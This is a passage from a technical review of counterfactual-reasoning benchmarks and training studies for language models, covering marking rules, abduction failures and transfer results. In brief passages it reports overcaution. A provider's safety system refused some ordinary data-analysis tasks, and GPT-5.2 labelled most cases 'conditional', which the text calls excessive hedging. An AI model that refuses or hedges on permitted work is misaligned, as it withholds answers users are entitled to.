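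Suppose we learn only that the patient recovered. There is a 1/3 chance that this patient was untreated, in which case recovery without the drug is certain. Otherwise, the chance of recovery without the drug is 40 per cent. The answer is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60 per cent, so the filter discards a question that does need abduction. This second error requires a numerical coincidence and removes only one question. The first is more serious, because it leaves questions in the test that a resampling answerer gets right. Comparing the counterfactual answer with the interventional one avoids both errors.

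### Four ways to mark the answer "4"

Suppose a language model answers the question about the remainder function with "4". Four marking rules give four different results.

CauSim's rule counts any outcome in the valid-answer set as correct, so "4" gets full marks. Exact set match requires the answer to be the whole set and nothing else, so "4" fails for omitting 1.

F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the given answers that are valid, with recall, the share of the valid answers that appear:

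F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The answer "4" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3.

Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the stated and true probabilities. The answer "4", treated as a claim of certainty, is off by 1/3 for the outcome 4 and by 1/3 for the outcome 1, so its distance is 1/3. A perfect answer has a distance of 0, and RLCausal accepts a distance of at most 0.01.

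| Answer | How the answerer got it | Any valid outcome | Exact set | F1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Found r = 2 only, or guessed r = 8 | Correct | Wrong | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | Assumed r = 3 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4, equally likely | Found r = 2 and 5, missed 8 | One answer only | Correct | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0 to 5, with 4 twice as likely as the rest | Resampled r | One answer only | Wrong | 1/2 | 4/7 |
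| 1 and 4, with 4 twice as likely | Full procedure | One answer only | Correct | 1 | 0 |

If any valid outcome is accepted, a guessed hidden value can pass. Someone who ignores the evidence and assumes r = 8 answers 4 and gets full marks. Language models do make such assumptions. Vashishtha and colleagues quote a response that assumed r = 3 in a different function because the problem would otherwise be "too complex to solve". In the remainder question, a random guess at r succeeds 3 times in 7.

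Astorga and colleagues argue that a model must carry out the three steps correctly to earn the reward. Their restriction to questions with one valid outcome makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. Suppose the function had returned 2 at x = 20, and the question set x to 18. Only r = 7 fits, so the only valid answer is 0. But r = 5, 6 and 8 also give 0 at x = 18, so a model that guesses r at random still has a 4 in 7 chance of answering correctly. Requiring the values of all endogenous variables, as CauSim does, makes lucky answers rarer in larger causal models.

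The reason given for the lenient rule is that people rarely attach explicit probabilities to what might have happened. That is true of ordinary conversation, but the rule doesn't work when we ask whether the floor would have been wet with the pump off. The evidence allows both "yes" and "no", so the rule counts both as correct and no model can get the question wrong.

Exact set match does not catch the resampling error in the pump question either, because an answerer who draws new weather still gets the valid set, {wet, dry}. Only a rule that uses probabilities separates the correct 4/7 from 1/4 (new weather) and 4/5 (unweighted counting). Exact set match also misses incomplete abduction when the contexts the answerer overlooks, such as r = 8, add no new outcome.

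F1 has a different weakness, because a model can score 1/2 here without using any of the evidence, by listing every output the function could produce. The scoring rule has a large effect on reported results. On the same if-else questions, GPT-4o scores 50.6 per cent by F1 and 25.6 per cent by exact match.

Under a strict probability rule, an arithmetic slip lowers a model's score as much as wrong reasoning does. Lu and colleagues suggest that their strict marking and difficult arithmetic may partly explain the poor results on counterfactual questions, and they also calculate scores with tolerances of up to 0.2. For the pump question, a tolerance of 0.2 would allow most slips and still reject both wrong procedures, whose answers are off by 0.32 and 0.23. On other questions, a wrong procedure may give an answer much closer to the right one. A test maker could therefore set a separate tolerance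 for each question, smaller than the gap between the counterfactual and interventional answers.

### Discrete or continuous noise

CauSim uses noise with a limited number of values so that a program can list them. Astorga and colleagues give two further reasons for limiting the values. With continuous noise, abduction generally requires a probability density, and prediction requires an integral over it, so a test would measure calculus as well as causal reasoning. Marking would also be harder, because two correct answers might differ in the last decimal place. Continuous quantities are manageable when each equation has one unknown, as in the lunch problem.

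But converting a continuous model into a discrete one can damage it. One CauSim example comes from a textbook network about smoking and cancer. In the original network, 3 per cent of smokers and 0.1 per cent of non-smokers develop cancer where pollution is low, and 5 per cent and 2 per cent where it is high. The program draws a noise value from 20 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and the patient has cancer if the value is below the relevant probability.

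The smallest of the 20 numbers is 0 and the next is about 0.053. All four probabilities lie between them, so the patient has cancer if and only if the number is 0. In the program, the cancer rate is therefore 5 per cent for everyone and no change to smoking or pollution affects cancer, so an answer key that is correct for the program is wrong for the network.

A finer grid would fix this but require far more computation. The network has five variables, so 20 noise values for each already make 3.2 million contexts, and 1,000 values for each would make 10^15. It takes less computation to divide the noise for cancer at the four probabilities of cancer. This gives five intervals, each with its own weight, including one below 0.001 and one above 0.05. All patients in the same interval respond to smoking and pollution in the same way, so grouping them doesn't change the answers.

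Unequal weights can cause rare values to be missed. CauSim finds the values a variable can take by running the program, 2,000 times by default. A value with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a one in seven chance of never appearing in those runs, and the answer key would then omit any outcome that depends on it. Reading the possible values from the code avoids this.

### Nonsense names

The main CauSim training programs, like the CounterBench stories, use meaningless names. In the vaccination example, someone who remembers that unvaccinated patients fare worse might answer "severe" without working out the strain. They couldn't take this shortcut if the variables were called "belu" and "mevu".

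Meaningless names also cause problems. In one CauSim program, the variable XQ takes the values "XQ" and "xq", so a reader can get the answer wrong by misreading a capital letter. Real questions are about things like drugs and accidents, and a score on questions with meaningless names may not carry over to them. Astorga and colleagues therefore keep a set of medical models for testing only. To write plain-language versions, they have a language model describe each program one variable at a time. They then have the description turned back into code and check that the new program behaves like the original.

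### How many contexts should fit the evidence

If every context still fits the evidence, the question needs no abduction. If only one fits, the question has a single answer, which is easy to mark under any rule. Between these extremes, the effect of an extra context depends on how answers are marked. When any valid outcome is accepted, extra contexts usually make the question easier because more answers are correct. When the answerer has to list every possible outcome, extra contexts make the question harder, because overlooking one can mean missing an outcome. When the answer is a probability, they mostly add arithmetic.

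For any question with a single required answer, a generator can calculate how often an answerer who ignores the evidence about the hidden values would be right. It runs the intervention in every context, including those the evidence excludes, and adds up the probabilities of the contexts that lead to a valid outcome. The result is 3/7 for the remainder question, 15 per cent for the vaccinated patient and 100 per cent for a yes-or-no question about the pump if both answers count. If a test maker set a limit of 20 per cent, only the question about the patient would be kept.

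## Accuracy when hidden values must be inferred

A test maker who has generated a question with a hidden value can ask it twice, once with the value in the prompt and once without. The function and the change of input stay the same, so the difference between the two scores shows how much accuracy a language model loses when it must infer the value. Vashishtha and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025, using code and word problems.

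### The same function with r revealed or withheld

Both versions of a code question instruct the model to reason through the function without running it. The researchers collected three replies to each question, each limited to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), and averaged the scores.

Vashishtha and colleagues report that withholding r lowered accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, with r withheld.

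| Model | If-else functions | Longer if-else functions | Three hidden numbers | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 77.9 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9 | 73.0 | 41.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 4.0 |

The top three are reasoning models, which learn in training to write out long working before they answer. The researchers describe reasoning models as nearly perfect when r is revealed and less than half right when it is withheld. Their results support the claim about withheld r only for functions with three hidden numbers. On the other tasks, all three models score above half with r withheld, and o4-mini reaches 90.2 per cent on the longer if-else functions.

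The drop of 25 to 40 points cannot apply to every task either. No score exceeds 100, so o4-mini lost at most 10 points on the longer if-else functions. Its average over the four tasks is 71 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet's is 56, so their average drops can be at most 29 and 44 points. The gap is widest on loops for models without reasoning training. Most of them score below 10 per cent there with r withheld and can score over 70 with it revealed.

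Some of the answers counted as wrong were partly right. On the if-else functions, o4-mini's F1 score, which gives partial credit, is 91.1. If that is an average over questions, the replies that missed the exact set still averaged about 0.63. That is close to the 2/3 that the answer "4" received in the remainder question, so many of these replies may have found one fitting value of r and missed another. On the functions with three hidden numbers, the same calculation gives 0.17, so most wrong replies were entirely wrong.

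The three-number task is also the only one on which o4-mini does worse than Claude 4 Sonnet. On the others, o4-mini scores 16 to 31 points higher. Ambiguous questions could be part of the reason. Many combinations of three numbers can produce the same output, and the printed example gives no range for any of them, so a model that searches widely may list outcomes that the answer key leaves out. The prompt's answer format may encourage this, because it has three placeholders however many answers are right. Vashishtha and colleagues do not examine this explanation.

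### Three patterns of failure

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and found three recurring faults. In some replies, the model tries every possible value of the hidden number. In others, it assumes a value and carries on. In the rest, it divides the problem into more and more cases, many of them irrelevant, and keeps repeating itself.

The printed examples appear to come from one function with nested loops, which returned 120 for an input of 15. One reply tries values of the hidden variable r, starting at 0, and works through the loops for each until the output matches. Another assumes that r = 3 and calculates an output of 36 for the new input of 12. By its own arithmetic, r = 3 would have given 45 for the original input, so checking that result against the observed 120 would have exposed the mistake. A third reply separates positive values of r from the rest, groups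 the positive ones by when the inner loop stops, and then subdivides those groups by remainder.

Assuming a value is a more serious fault than trying every value, because it skips abduction entirely. Trying every value, as in the tables for the pump and the remainder function, is a correct method of abduction. It is slow, and it never ends if the range is unlimited, but a model that does it carefully over a known, limited range will find every context that fits.

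Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate the reasoning in each reply from 1 to 5 for planning and again for execution. The planning score measures whether the reply reasons back from the evidence to the hidden value and then forward to the new outcome, and the execution score measures whether the calculations are right. Among the untrained Qwen2.5 models, execution improved with size but planning did not. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on planning than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four tasks, and higher than the 72-billion-parameter model on two. The researchers conclude that larger models calculate better but are no better at abduction.

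Under the marking instructions, a reply gets the top planning score if it sets up an equation from the original input and output, and the lowest if it begins by trying every value of r. Someone who tried all seven values in the remainder function, kept 2, 5 and 8, and answered "1 and 4" could therefore get a low planning mark for a perfect answer. If larger models calculate well enough to rely on trial and error, their planning marks would stay low even if they understood the procedure. Accuracy does rise with size, and on the functions with three hidden numbers, exact match goes from 7.4 per cent for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 37.0 per cent for the one with 72 billion.

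### Abduction or arithmetic?

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that language models typically struggle at the abduction step. The accuracy gap between the versions with r revealed and r withheld does not establish this alone, because withholding r also adds arithmetic, as in the loop question. The remainder function needs one run when r is revealed, but an answerer who tries every value when r is withheld needs ten runs, seven at x = 20 and then one at x = 10 for each of the three values that fit.

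Suppose a model follows the right procedure but makes a slip in one run out of twenty. It scores 95 per cent with r revealed. With r withheld, it would score only 60 per cent if all ten runs had to be right. But some slips don't change the answer to this question, since overlooking r = 8 makes no difference when r = 2 also leads to 4. If a slip is equally likely to produce any of the wrong remainders, the score is about 80 per cent. So withholding r can lower the score by 15 points without any failure of abduction, and the drop could be larger for a longer function.

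A skilled answerer would not need ten runs, because two short equations can replace the seven runs at x = 20. If r is below 5, then 20 + r must leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, so r is 2. If r is 5 or more, 20 × r must leave that remainder, so r is 5 or 8. The amount of work therefore depends partly on how well the answerer reasons backwards, which the planning marks were meant to measure.

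The word problems are a better test because the solver can recover the hidden value with one short equation. In the office lunch problem, the revealed version takes four operations, and the withheld version takes four more to recover the fee from the total for six trays. If a model gets four operations right with probability p, it should get eight right with probability p². The last column of the table applies this rule to the revealed scores.

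| Model | Value revealed | Value withheld | Expected from twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1 | 82.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 68.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.5 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 73.1 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.3 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.4 | 9.0 | 3.4 |

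Five of the eight models did better with the value withheld than the rule predicts, so extra arithmetic is enough to explain their drop in accuracy. GPT-4o fell 18 points short of the prediction, Llama fell 8 points short, and Qwen2.5 32B fell 5 points short. The rule is rough, since not every problem doubles in length. It also treats errors as independent, although a problem that is hard in one version is probably hard in the other, so it should tend to predict too large a drop. Extra arithmetic therefore has difficulty explaining GPT-4o's shortfall, which is the study's best evidence that a missing value itself makes problems harder.

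A solver can answer the lunch problem without working out the fee. Every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so dividing the total by 6 and multiplying by 11 gives the right answer. This shortcut takes two operations, fewer than the usual method requires even when the fee is revealed. It fails for problems with a flat fee.

### Controls

Four more versions of a question would help separate the effect of abduction from the effect of workload. The table shows each one for the remainder function.

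| Control | Question | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction only | The function returned 4 at x = 20. Which values of r from 2 to 8 fit? | Inferring the hidden value |
| Fitting contexts supplied | r is 2, 5 or 8. What could the function return at x = 10? | Carrying several possibilities forward |
| Matched number of runs | What does it return at x = 20 for each r from 2 to 8, and at x = 10 for r = 2, 5 and 8? | Repeated calculation |
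| Code execution allowed | The original question, with permission to run Python | Knowing what to calculate |

Astorga and colleagues converted problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, into causal models and used them to test a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, without further training. It correctly answered 65.4 per cent of abduction-only questions, 39.3 per cent of questions that only required running the causal model forward, 23.1 per cent of counterfactual questions and 14.1 per cent of interventional ones.

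Abduction has the highest score of the four tasks, but its prompts normally give the value of every endogenous variable, and any set of noise values that reproduces them counts as correct. Many noise values in a converted word problem are probably just its starting quantities, such as the number of sandwiches sold, and copying these from the prompt is much easier than inferring r from a remainder. Copying may also explain why the counterfactual score is higher than the interventional one, because a counterfactual prompt can give the values of variables that the intervention doesn't change.

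Neither Astorga and colleagues nor Vashishtha and colleagues supplied the list of fitting contexts or matched the number of runs, although the word problems come close to matching it. Vashishtha and colleagues also did not allow code execution. Allowing it would remove most slips and make conceptual errors easy to see. A model that understands the question would write a program like the two-line answer key, while one that resamples the noise would rerun the function for all seven values of r.

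*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) lets models run code as agents in a sealed computing environment. Each task gives the model a story, a table of generated data and a question about causes. On the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 per cent on average over three runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6, but its provider's safety system refused some tasks, which affected the score. The results show that newer models can do causal data analysis with tools, but each score combines all three of Pearl's levels. The counterfactual tasks also ask about averages, such as the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, so no task requires inferring the hidden conditions of one case.

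Breaking a counterfactual question into stages does not guarantee a test of abduction. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks questions from 11 existing datasets into four stages: identifying the variables, drawing the causal graph, finding the change and working out the new outcome. None of these stages involves inferring anything hidden. In the paper's main example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours and scored 85. The equations contain only tutoring, income and study time, so every low-income student without tutoring scores 78, and the observed score adds no information about this student.

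### GPT-5.5 on CauSim

GPT-5.5 correctly answered 44.73 per cent of CauSim's questions about nonsense-word models and 60.88 per cent of those about medical models. These are averages over equal numbers of interventional and counterfactual questions. Astorga and colleagues give the breakdown in an appendix.

| Untrained model | Nonsense, interventional | Nonsense, counterfactual | Medical, interventional | Medical, counterfactual |
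|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.03 | 44.43 | 61.34 | 60.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.67 | 23.00 | 40.31 | 38.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.63 | 22.33 | 28.55 | 29.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.53 | 13.93 | 18.62 | 17.90 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy on the two kinds of question differs by less than one point, compared with drops of 25 to 40 points in the code test. The prompts may explain some of this contrast. CauSim's counterfactual prompts name and explain the three steps, forbid resampling and point out that the evidence need not hold after the intervention. A model can follow these instructions without ever having learned the procedure. The code prompts only ask what the output could have been with "everything else unchanged".

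The inference is also easier in many CauSim questions. A prompt may give most of the noise values and the value of a variable that depends directly on a missing one, leaving little to search. Some questions, like the one whose answer the prompt already states, need no evidence. Rerunning the paired code test with CauSim's instructions would show how much of the gap comes from not knowing the procedure and how much from the search.

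The low scores probably have little to do with counterfactuals. GPT-5.5 got more than half of the nonsense-word interventional questions wrong, but the printed example of such a question gives every noise value and requires only looking up which text each of five short functions returns. For instance, the input "cc" makes one variable "xq" instead of "XQ", which makes another "nul". Such lookups should be easy for a frontier model of 2026. The strict answer format, the strings that differ only in capital letters and the requirement to get every variable right may lower the score. Astorga and colleagues caution that they did not match inference settings between GPT-5.5 and the other models, and they treat the figures as reference points.

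Accuracy depends much more on the number of variables than on the type of question. On nonsense-word models written out in plain language, the untrained base model answered 59 per cent of counterfactual questions correctly with one variable, 34 per cent with two, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with ten. Its scores on interventional questions were 58, 32, 19 and 2 per cent for the same numbers of variables. This would fit with most errors being mistakes in following the functions forward, which both kinds of question require.

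### When the evidence leaves the answer open

Sometimes the facts do not settle the answer, as with the patient in the drug trial who took the drug and recovered, and the correct response is to say so. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tests this with CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases in ordinary language, 100 of which concern counterfactuals. The model must label each counterfactual claim valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means the answer depends on something the story does not specify. Human annotators agreed on the correct labels.

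In the best-known result, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 per cent on a measure Chang calls Safety, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 20 per cent. Safety is the share of invalid claims that a model rejects, so it does not measure how often a model recognises an open case. GPT-5.2 labelled 92 per cent of the cases "conditional", so it seems to have treated many settled cases as open. A model that gave this label every time would score 0 on Safety while getting every open case right. Chang reports how often each model answered "conditional" but not how often that answer was correct, which is needed to judge whether models recognise open cases.

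The published numbers also conflict. The confidence intervals for the 20 per cent score (12.7 to 29.2) and the 92 per cent rate both correspond to 100 cases, but one set of 100 replies cannot contain 20 labelled invalid and 92 labelled conditional. In another table, Chang describes the same 20 per cent as a tendency to accept invalid claims, which is the opposite of excessive caution. The breakdown of errors lists GPT-5.2's accuracy as 59.5 per cent and excessive hedging as only 15 per cent. GPT-5.2 may well hedge too much, but these figures are too inconsistent to show how much, or to establish that newer models are worse at counterfactuals.

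Chang argues that GPT-5.2 has the relevant causal knowledge but fails to use it when choosing a final label. As evidence, Chang uses a procedure in which a second model, without access to the correct labels, checks whether GPT-5.2's answer follows from its reasoning. If it does not, GPT-5.2 tries again. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" less often under this procedure. But the retry prompt also tells the model to be highly sceptical and rigorous, which could change its answers even without the check. Chang acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effects of the procedure's components.

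Questions built from explicit models avoid disputes about which ones are open, because a question is open whenever it has more than one valid answer. The remainder question is open. It would be settled if the function had returned 2 instead of 4, because only r = 7 would fit and the output at x = 10 would have to be 3. A test maker could mix questions of both kinds and offer "the evidence does not settle it" as a possible answer. A language model that always or never gave that answer would then get every question of one kind wrong.

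Leban and colleagues already score abstention in this way for questions about averages. Some of their stories include a hidden common cause that makes the requested effect impossible to determine from the data, and a model is marked correct on these only if it declines to give a number. A model that abstains when an answer exists scores zero. These questions are among the right-or-wrong tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 per cent, so at least one recent model can usually tell whether the effect can be determined when it has data and tools to work with.

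## Whether training teaches the procedure

A language model that learns abduction, action and prediction as a general skill from one kind of question should improve on other kinds that need the same steps. If it improves only on questions like the ones it practiced, a good test score may reflect little more than familiarity with the format. Three of the teams that built question generators have tested whether the improvement carries over by training small models from the open Qwen2.5 family.

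Researchers used two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they give a model questions with correct answers, often worked out step by step, and adjust it to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### From if-else code to loops and word problems

Vashishtha and colleagues trained models only on if-else functions with one hidden number. For the supervised version, they gave 5,500 questions to a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had up to eight attempts to answer each one correctly. They then trained the smaller models on its written reasoning. In the reinforcement learning version, a reply earned a reward only if it gave the exact set of valid answers. The table shows exact-match scores, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter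 model (7B).

| Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else functions (the training type) | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else functions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Three hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning did better on all four tests, and it doubled the score on functions with three hidden numbers, which the model had never seen in training. On loops the gain was small, at about 39 correct answers out of 480 instead of 16. The model that supplied the worked answers for supervised training scored 63.1 per cent on the same test, but those answers covered only if-else code, and what the supervised model learned from them did not carry over to loops.

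Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that supervised training fails, and mostly does harm, when the structure of the problem changes. Their code results support this only for loops, where the scores of the 3B and 7B models fell by about one point or less. On functions with three hidden numbers, supervised training helped models of every size, raising the score of the smallest (1.5B) from 7.4 to 20.7 per cent. On the type of problem used in training, the 1.5B model also scored higher after supervised training (44.4 per cent) than after reinforcement learning (20.2 per cent).

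The word problems provide the best evidence of a transferable skill. Reinforcement learning on code improved all three models' scores on them, with larger gains for larger models, whereas supervised training did not help. A word problem about catering trays has little in common with an if-else function, except that both require the solver to recover a hidden value and use it again.

However, practice on code could also have made the models more careful at arithmetic. Giving the trained models the word problems with the hidden cost revealed would test this. If they improved just as much on those, the training would have taught calculation rather than abduction. The team compared the hidden-cost and revealed-cost versions only for untrained models.

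The marks for written reasoning also suggest that reinforcement learning changed the models' method. On all four code tests, the models trained with it had the highest planning scores, but their execution scores fell sharply on loops and on functions with three hidden numbers. Vashishtha and colleagues infer that these models had learned the right strategy but failed at the calculations. The supervised models had lower planning scores on unfamiliar code, where they went back to habits such as assuming a value for the hidden number. Because the planning marks favor one valid method over another, they are better evidence that the models changed their style than that they improved at abduction.

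### Reinforcement learning on probability questions

Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on RLCausal, their set of probability questions. They trained separate models for each of Pearl's three levels, using 8,000 questions per level. The supervised models learned to give only the answer, while the models trained with reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the training and test questions came from the same level.

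| Size | Interventional, supervised | Interventional, reinforcement | Observational, supervised | Observational, reinforcement | Counterfactual, supervised | Counterfactual, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 56.4 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 26.3 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| 7B | 58.2 | 90.4 | 40.4 | 57.4 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| 32B | 69.8 | 97.4 | 48.0 | 78.0 | 18.1 | 16.4 |

At 7B and above, reinforcement learning did far better than the other method on interventional and observational questions. On counterfactual questions it never did better, and no model reached 20 per cent. The two methods differed there by only about 12 questions out of 712 at both 7B and 32B, so the more important result is that both failed.

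Lu and colleagues attribute this to what the models could do before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time. In the replies they read, no model tried to build a twin network or infer the exogenous variables, before or after training. Adding twin-network instructions to the prompt made little difference. The 3B model had a similar problem at all three levels. Before training it usually attempted the calculation and got it wrong, and after training about four in five of its replies skipped the calculation and just stated a number.

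The full results suggest another explanation, that training often rewarded answers reached without counterfactual reasoning. In most of the counterfactual test questions, the target's probability does not change, so the team's filter kept only 712 of the 8,000. But the team trained on unfiltered questions. If the training set was like the test set, a model could have earned the reward on about nine in ten questions by working out the target's ordinary probability and ignoring both the evidence and the intervention.

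Two other results fit this explanation. On the unfiltered test, reinforcement learning does beat supervised training, by 66.2 to 51.0 per cent at 7B and by 73.3 to 59.2 at 32B. Training on counterfactual questions raised the 7B model's score on interventional questions from 51.0 to 86.3 per cent, but its score on counterfactual questions only from 7.3 to 13.6. A 7B model trained on observational questions scored slightly higher on the counterfactual test, at 14.7 per cent. The models seem to have learned to add up probabilities, which questions at every level require, but nothing specific to counterfactuals.

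Lu and colleagues also tested models on an easier set of 790 counterfactual questions from CLadder, rewritten as causal models with three or four variables and deterministic mechanisms. The 7B model scored 84.9 per cent after reinforcement learning, up from 67.5, and the 32B model scored 99.7. In the printed example, either of two causes makes a room dark, and the question gives the state of one cause and changes the other. As with the rain gauge, the intervention cannot affect the observed variable, so the question does not require abduction. If the other questions are similar, these scores show that the models can follow rules from cause to effect.

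### Why the two studies disagree

The answer to a code question is a short list of whole numbers, while the answer to an RLCausal question is a probability. The function in a code question also includes the hidden number by name, but RLCausal's hidden variables are coins that the prompt describes in one general sentence. A model that has never seen this convention has to work out that the coins are what it should infer.

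The RLCausal calculations are also much longer than those for the if-else functions, where solving one or two short equations is often enough to find the hidden number. Of the 712 filtered RLCausal questions, all but 24 involve at least eight relevant variables, and some involve as many as 30. One mistake in a long sum can make the answer wrong by more than the permitted 0.01.

Low starting scores alone do not explain the difference. Vashishtha and colleagues' 3B model rose from 11.8 per cent to 55.2 on if-else code after reinforcement learning, while Lu and colleagues' 32B model rose only from 11.0 per cent to 16.4 on counterfactual questions. How the models got their few early successes probably matters more. In the code questions, ignoring the evidence usually produces the wrong set, so the rewarded attempts probably included many that had worked back to the hidden number. In RLCausal,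 attempts that ignored the evidence usually earned the reward anyway.

Vashishtha and colleagues also trained their supervised models on worked answers, while Lu and colleagues used final answers alone. To check how much this mattered, Lu and colleagues had the untrained 7B model answer each training question 32 times and trained it on the correct attempts. This raised its score on interventional questions from 51.0 to 75.8 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for training on final answers alone and 90.4 per cent for reinforcement learning. Worked answers therefore account for part of the advantage of reinforcement learning on these questions. On counterfactual questions, the model trained on worked answers scored 10.3 per cent, worse than the model trained on final answers alone.

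### Larger causal models and new subjects

Astorga and colleagues also trained a model on its own correct solutions, but they increased the difficulty in stages. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters first attempted questions about causal models with two variables. They kept the solutions that a program confirmed, trained the model on them, and had the improved model attempt questions with four variables, then six, then eight. The four stages used 64,800 questions in total, half interventional and half counterfactual.

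Training raised the score from 14.73 to 39.18 per cent on new nonsense-word models with up to ten variables, and from 18.26 to 31.07 per cent on medical models, which the training never included. The same training without fresh attempts at each stage gave smaller gains, as did training on only the easiest or only the hardest models. The score kept rising as the team added training questions.

The improvement also carried over to a different form of writing. Training on nonsense-word programs prepared the model for plain-language medical descriptions better than training on plain-language nonsense did, and training on both, one after the other, worked best. In another experiment, a 7B model gained about as much from training on causal models it had written itself as from training on ones written by GPT-5.

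These results contradict any general claim that supervised training fails to transfer. The training material may explain the difference. Astorga and colleagues' model practised on a wide variety of programs and learned from its own solutions, while Vashishtha and colleagues' models copied the style of a stronger model on functions from eight templates. But these tests were also less demanding in one way, because a medical program has the same form as a nonsense-word program, with different names and rules, whereas a loop is a new kind of code.

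The results are weak evidence that the model learned the three steps. CauSim's counterfactual prompts already explain the steps, and the untrained model was about equally bad at interventional and counterfactual questions. Most of the gain could come from the model following a chain of functions more accurately. Astorga and colleagues warn that better scores on new material do not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying mechanisms.

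### Copying the noise of one example

Training a network from scratch makes it easier to see what it has to learn. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, did this with sequences of numbers in place of text. Each sequence has its own rule of the form

y = βx + u

where β is a fixed slope and u is noise that differs from example to example. The network sees several pairs of x and y, then a marker that points to one of the pairs, then a new value of x. It has to predict what y would have been in that pair if x had had the new value.

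Suppose the slope is 2 and the marker points to the pair x = 1, y = 2.5. The noise in that pair is 2.5 − 2 × 1 = 0.5. If the new x is 3, the answer is 2 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.5. Resampling the noise instead of keeping it would give 6 on average. The prompt doesn't give the slope, so the network must first estimate it from all the pairs.

The main network was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the same design as GPT-2. It learned the task almost perfectly when given enough pairs. Three older types of network that read a sequence one item at a time also learned it, but the transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest examples. Transformers also learned versions of the task with curved functions and with noise that was multiplied in rather than added.

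Miller and colleagues prove that such questions do not require the network to work out the noise as a separate quantity. For the linear rule, the answer is

y* = y + β(x* − x)

where x and y come from the marked pair, x* is the new input and y* is the answer. With the numbers above, this gives 2.5 + 2 × (3 − 1) = 6.5, and u appears nowhere. The same holds for any rule in which, for a given x, every noise value produces a different y. The office lunch problem has the same kind of shortcut. The remainder function does not meet the condition, because three values of its hidden number give the same output.

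A network that answers correctly on an invertible rule may be performing abduction and prediction as separate steps, or it may have learned a single formula that combines them. Both methods always give the same answer, so only studying the network's internal workings could distinguish them.

The team's experiments on mechanism suggest that the network copies values. Transformers have attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, and other layers that process each position separately. A version with only attention layers learned the task, while a version without them did no better than always guessing the average. The version without attention had to fail, because its last position receives no information about the earlier pairs. A more informative experiment varied depth. With eight attention units in total, networks that spread them over several layers had lower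 error than a network with all eight in one layer. This is consistent with the network first finding the marked pair, then copying its values and combining them with the slope.

Training on more varied sequences also lowered the error, including on slopes and noise drawn from a different distribution. But these were small networks trained on one task with synthetic numbers. The results show that a transformer can learn to carry noise over from one case to another when the noise can be recovered by subtraction. They do not show that a model trained on ordinary text has learned this, or that it could handle evidence that fits several contexts.

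### Changing a fact and changing it back

Training on counterfactual questions normally requires an answer key. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need one, called double counterfactual consistency. A language model answers a question, answers it again with one fact changed, and answers it a third time with the change undone. The model passes if its third answer matches its first.

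A model might work out the cost of six trays with a known fee, then the cost of 11 trays, then the cost of six again. Lin and colleagues argue that to pass, the model must make both changes correctly and predict the result of the first. They present the pass rate as a measure of causal reasoning separate from accuracy, because a model can be wrong about the original question and still give the same answer both times.

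The check is easier to pass than this suggests. A model that gets the cost of 11 trays wrong can still get the right total for six when it returns to the original problem, because it only has to solve that problem again. A model that ignores both changes gives the same answer three times and also passes. In the standard version, the model gives all three answers in one reply, so it can copy its first answer. Like CounterBench's basic questions, the test problems state all the facts, so the check does not measure abduction.

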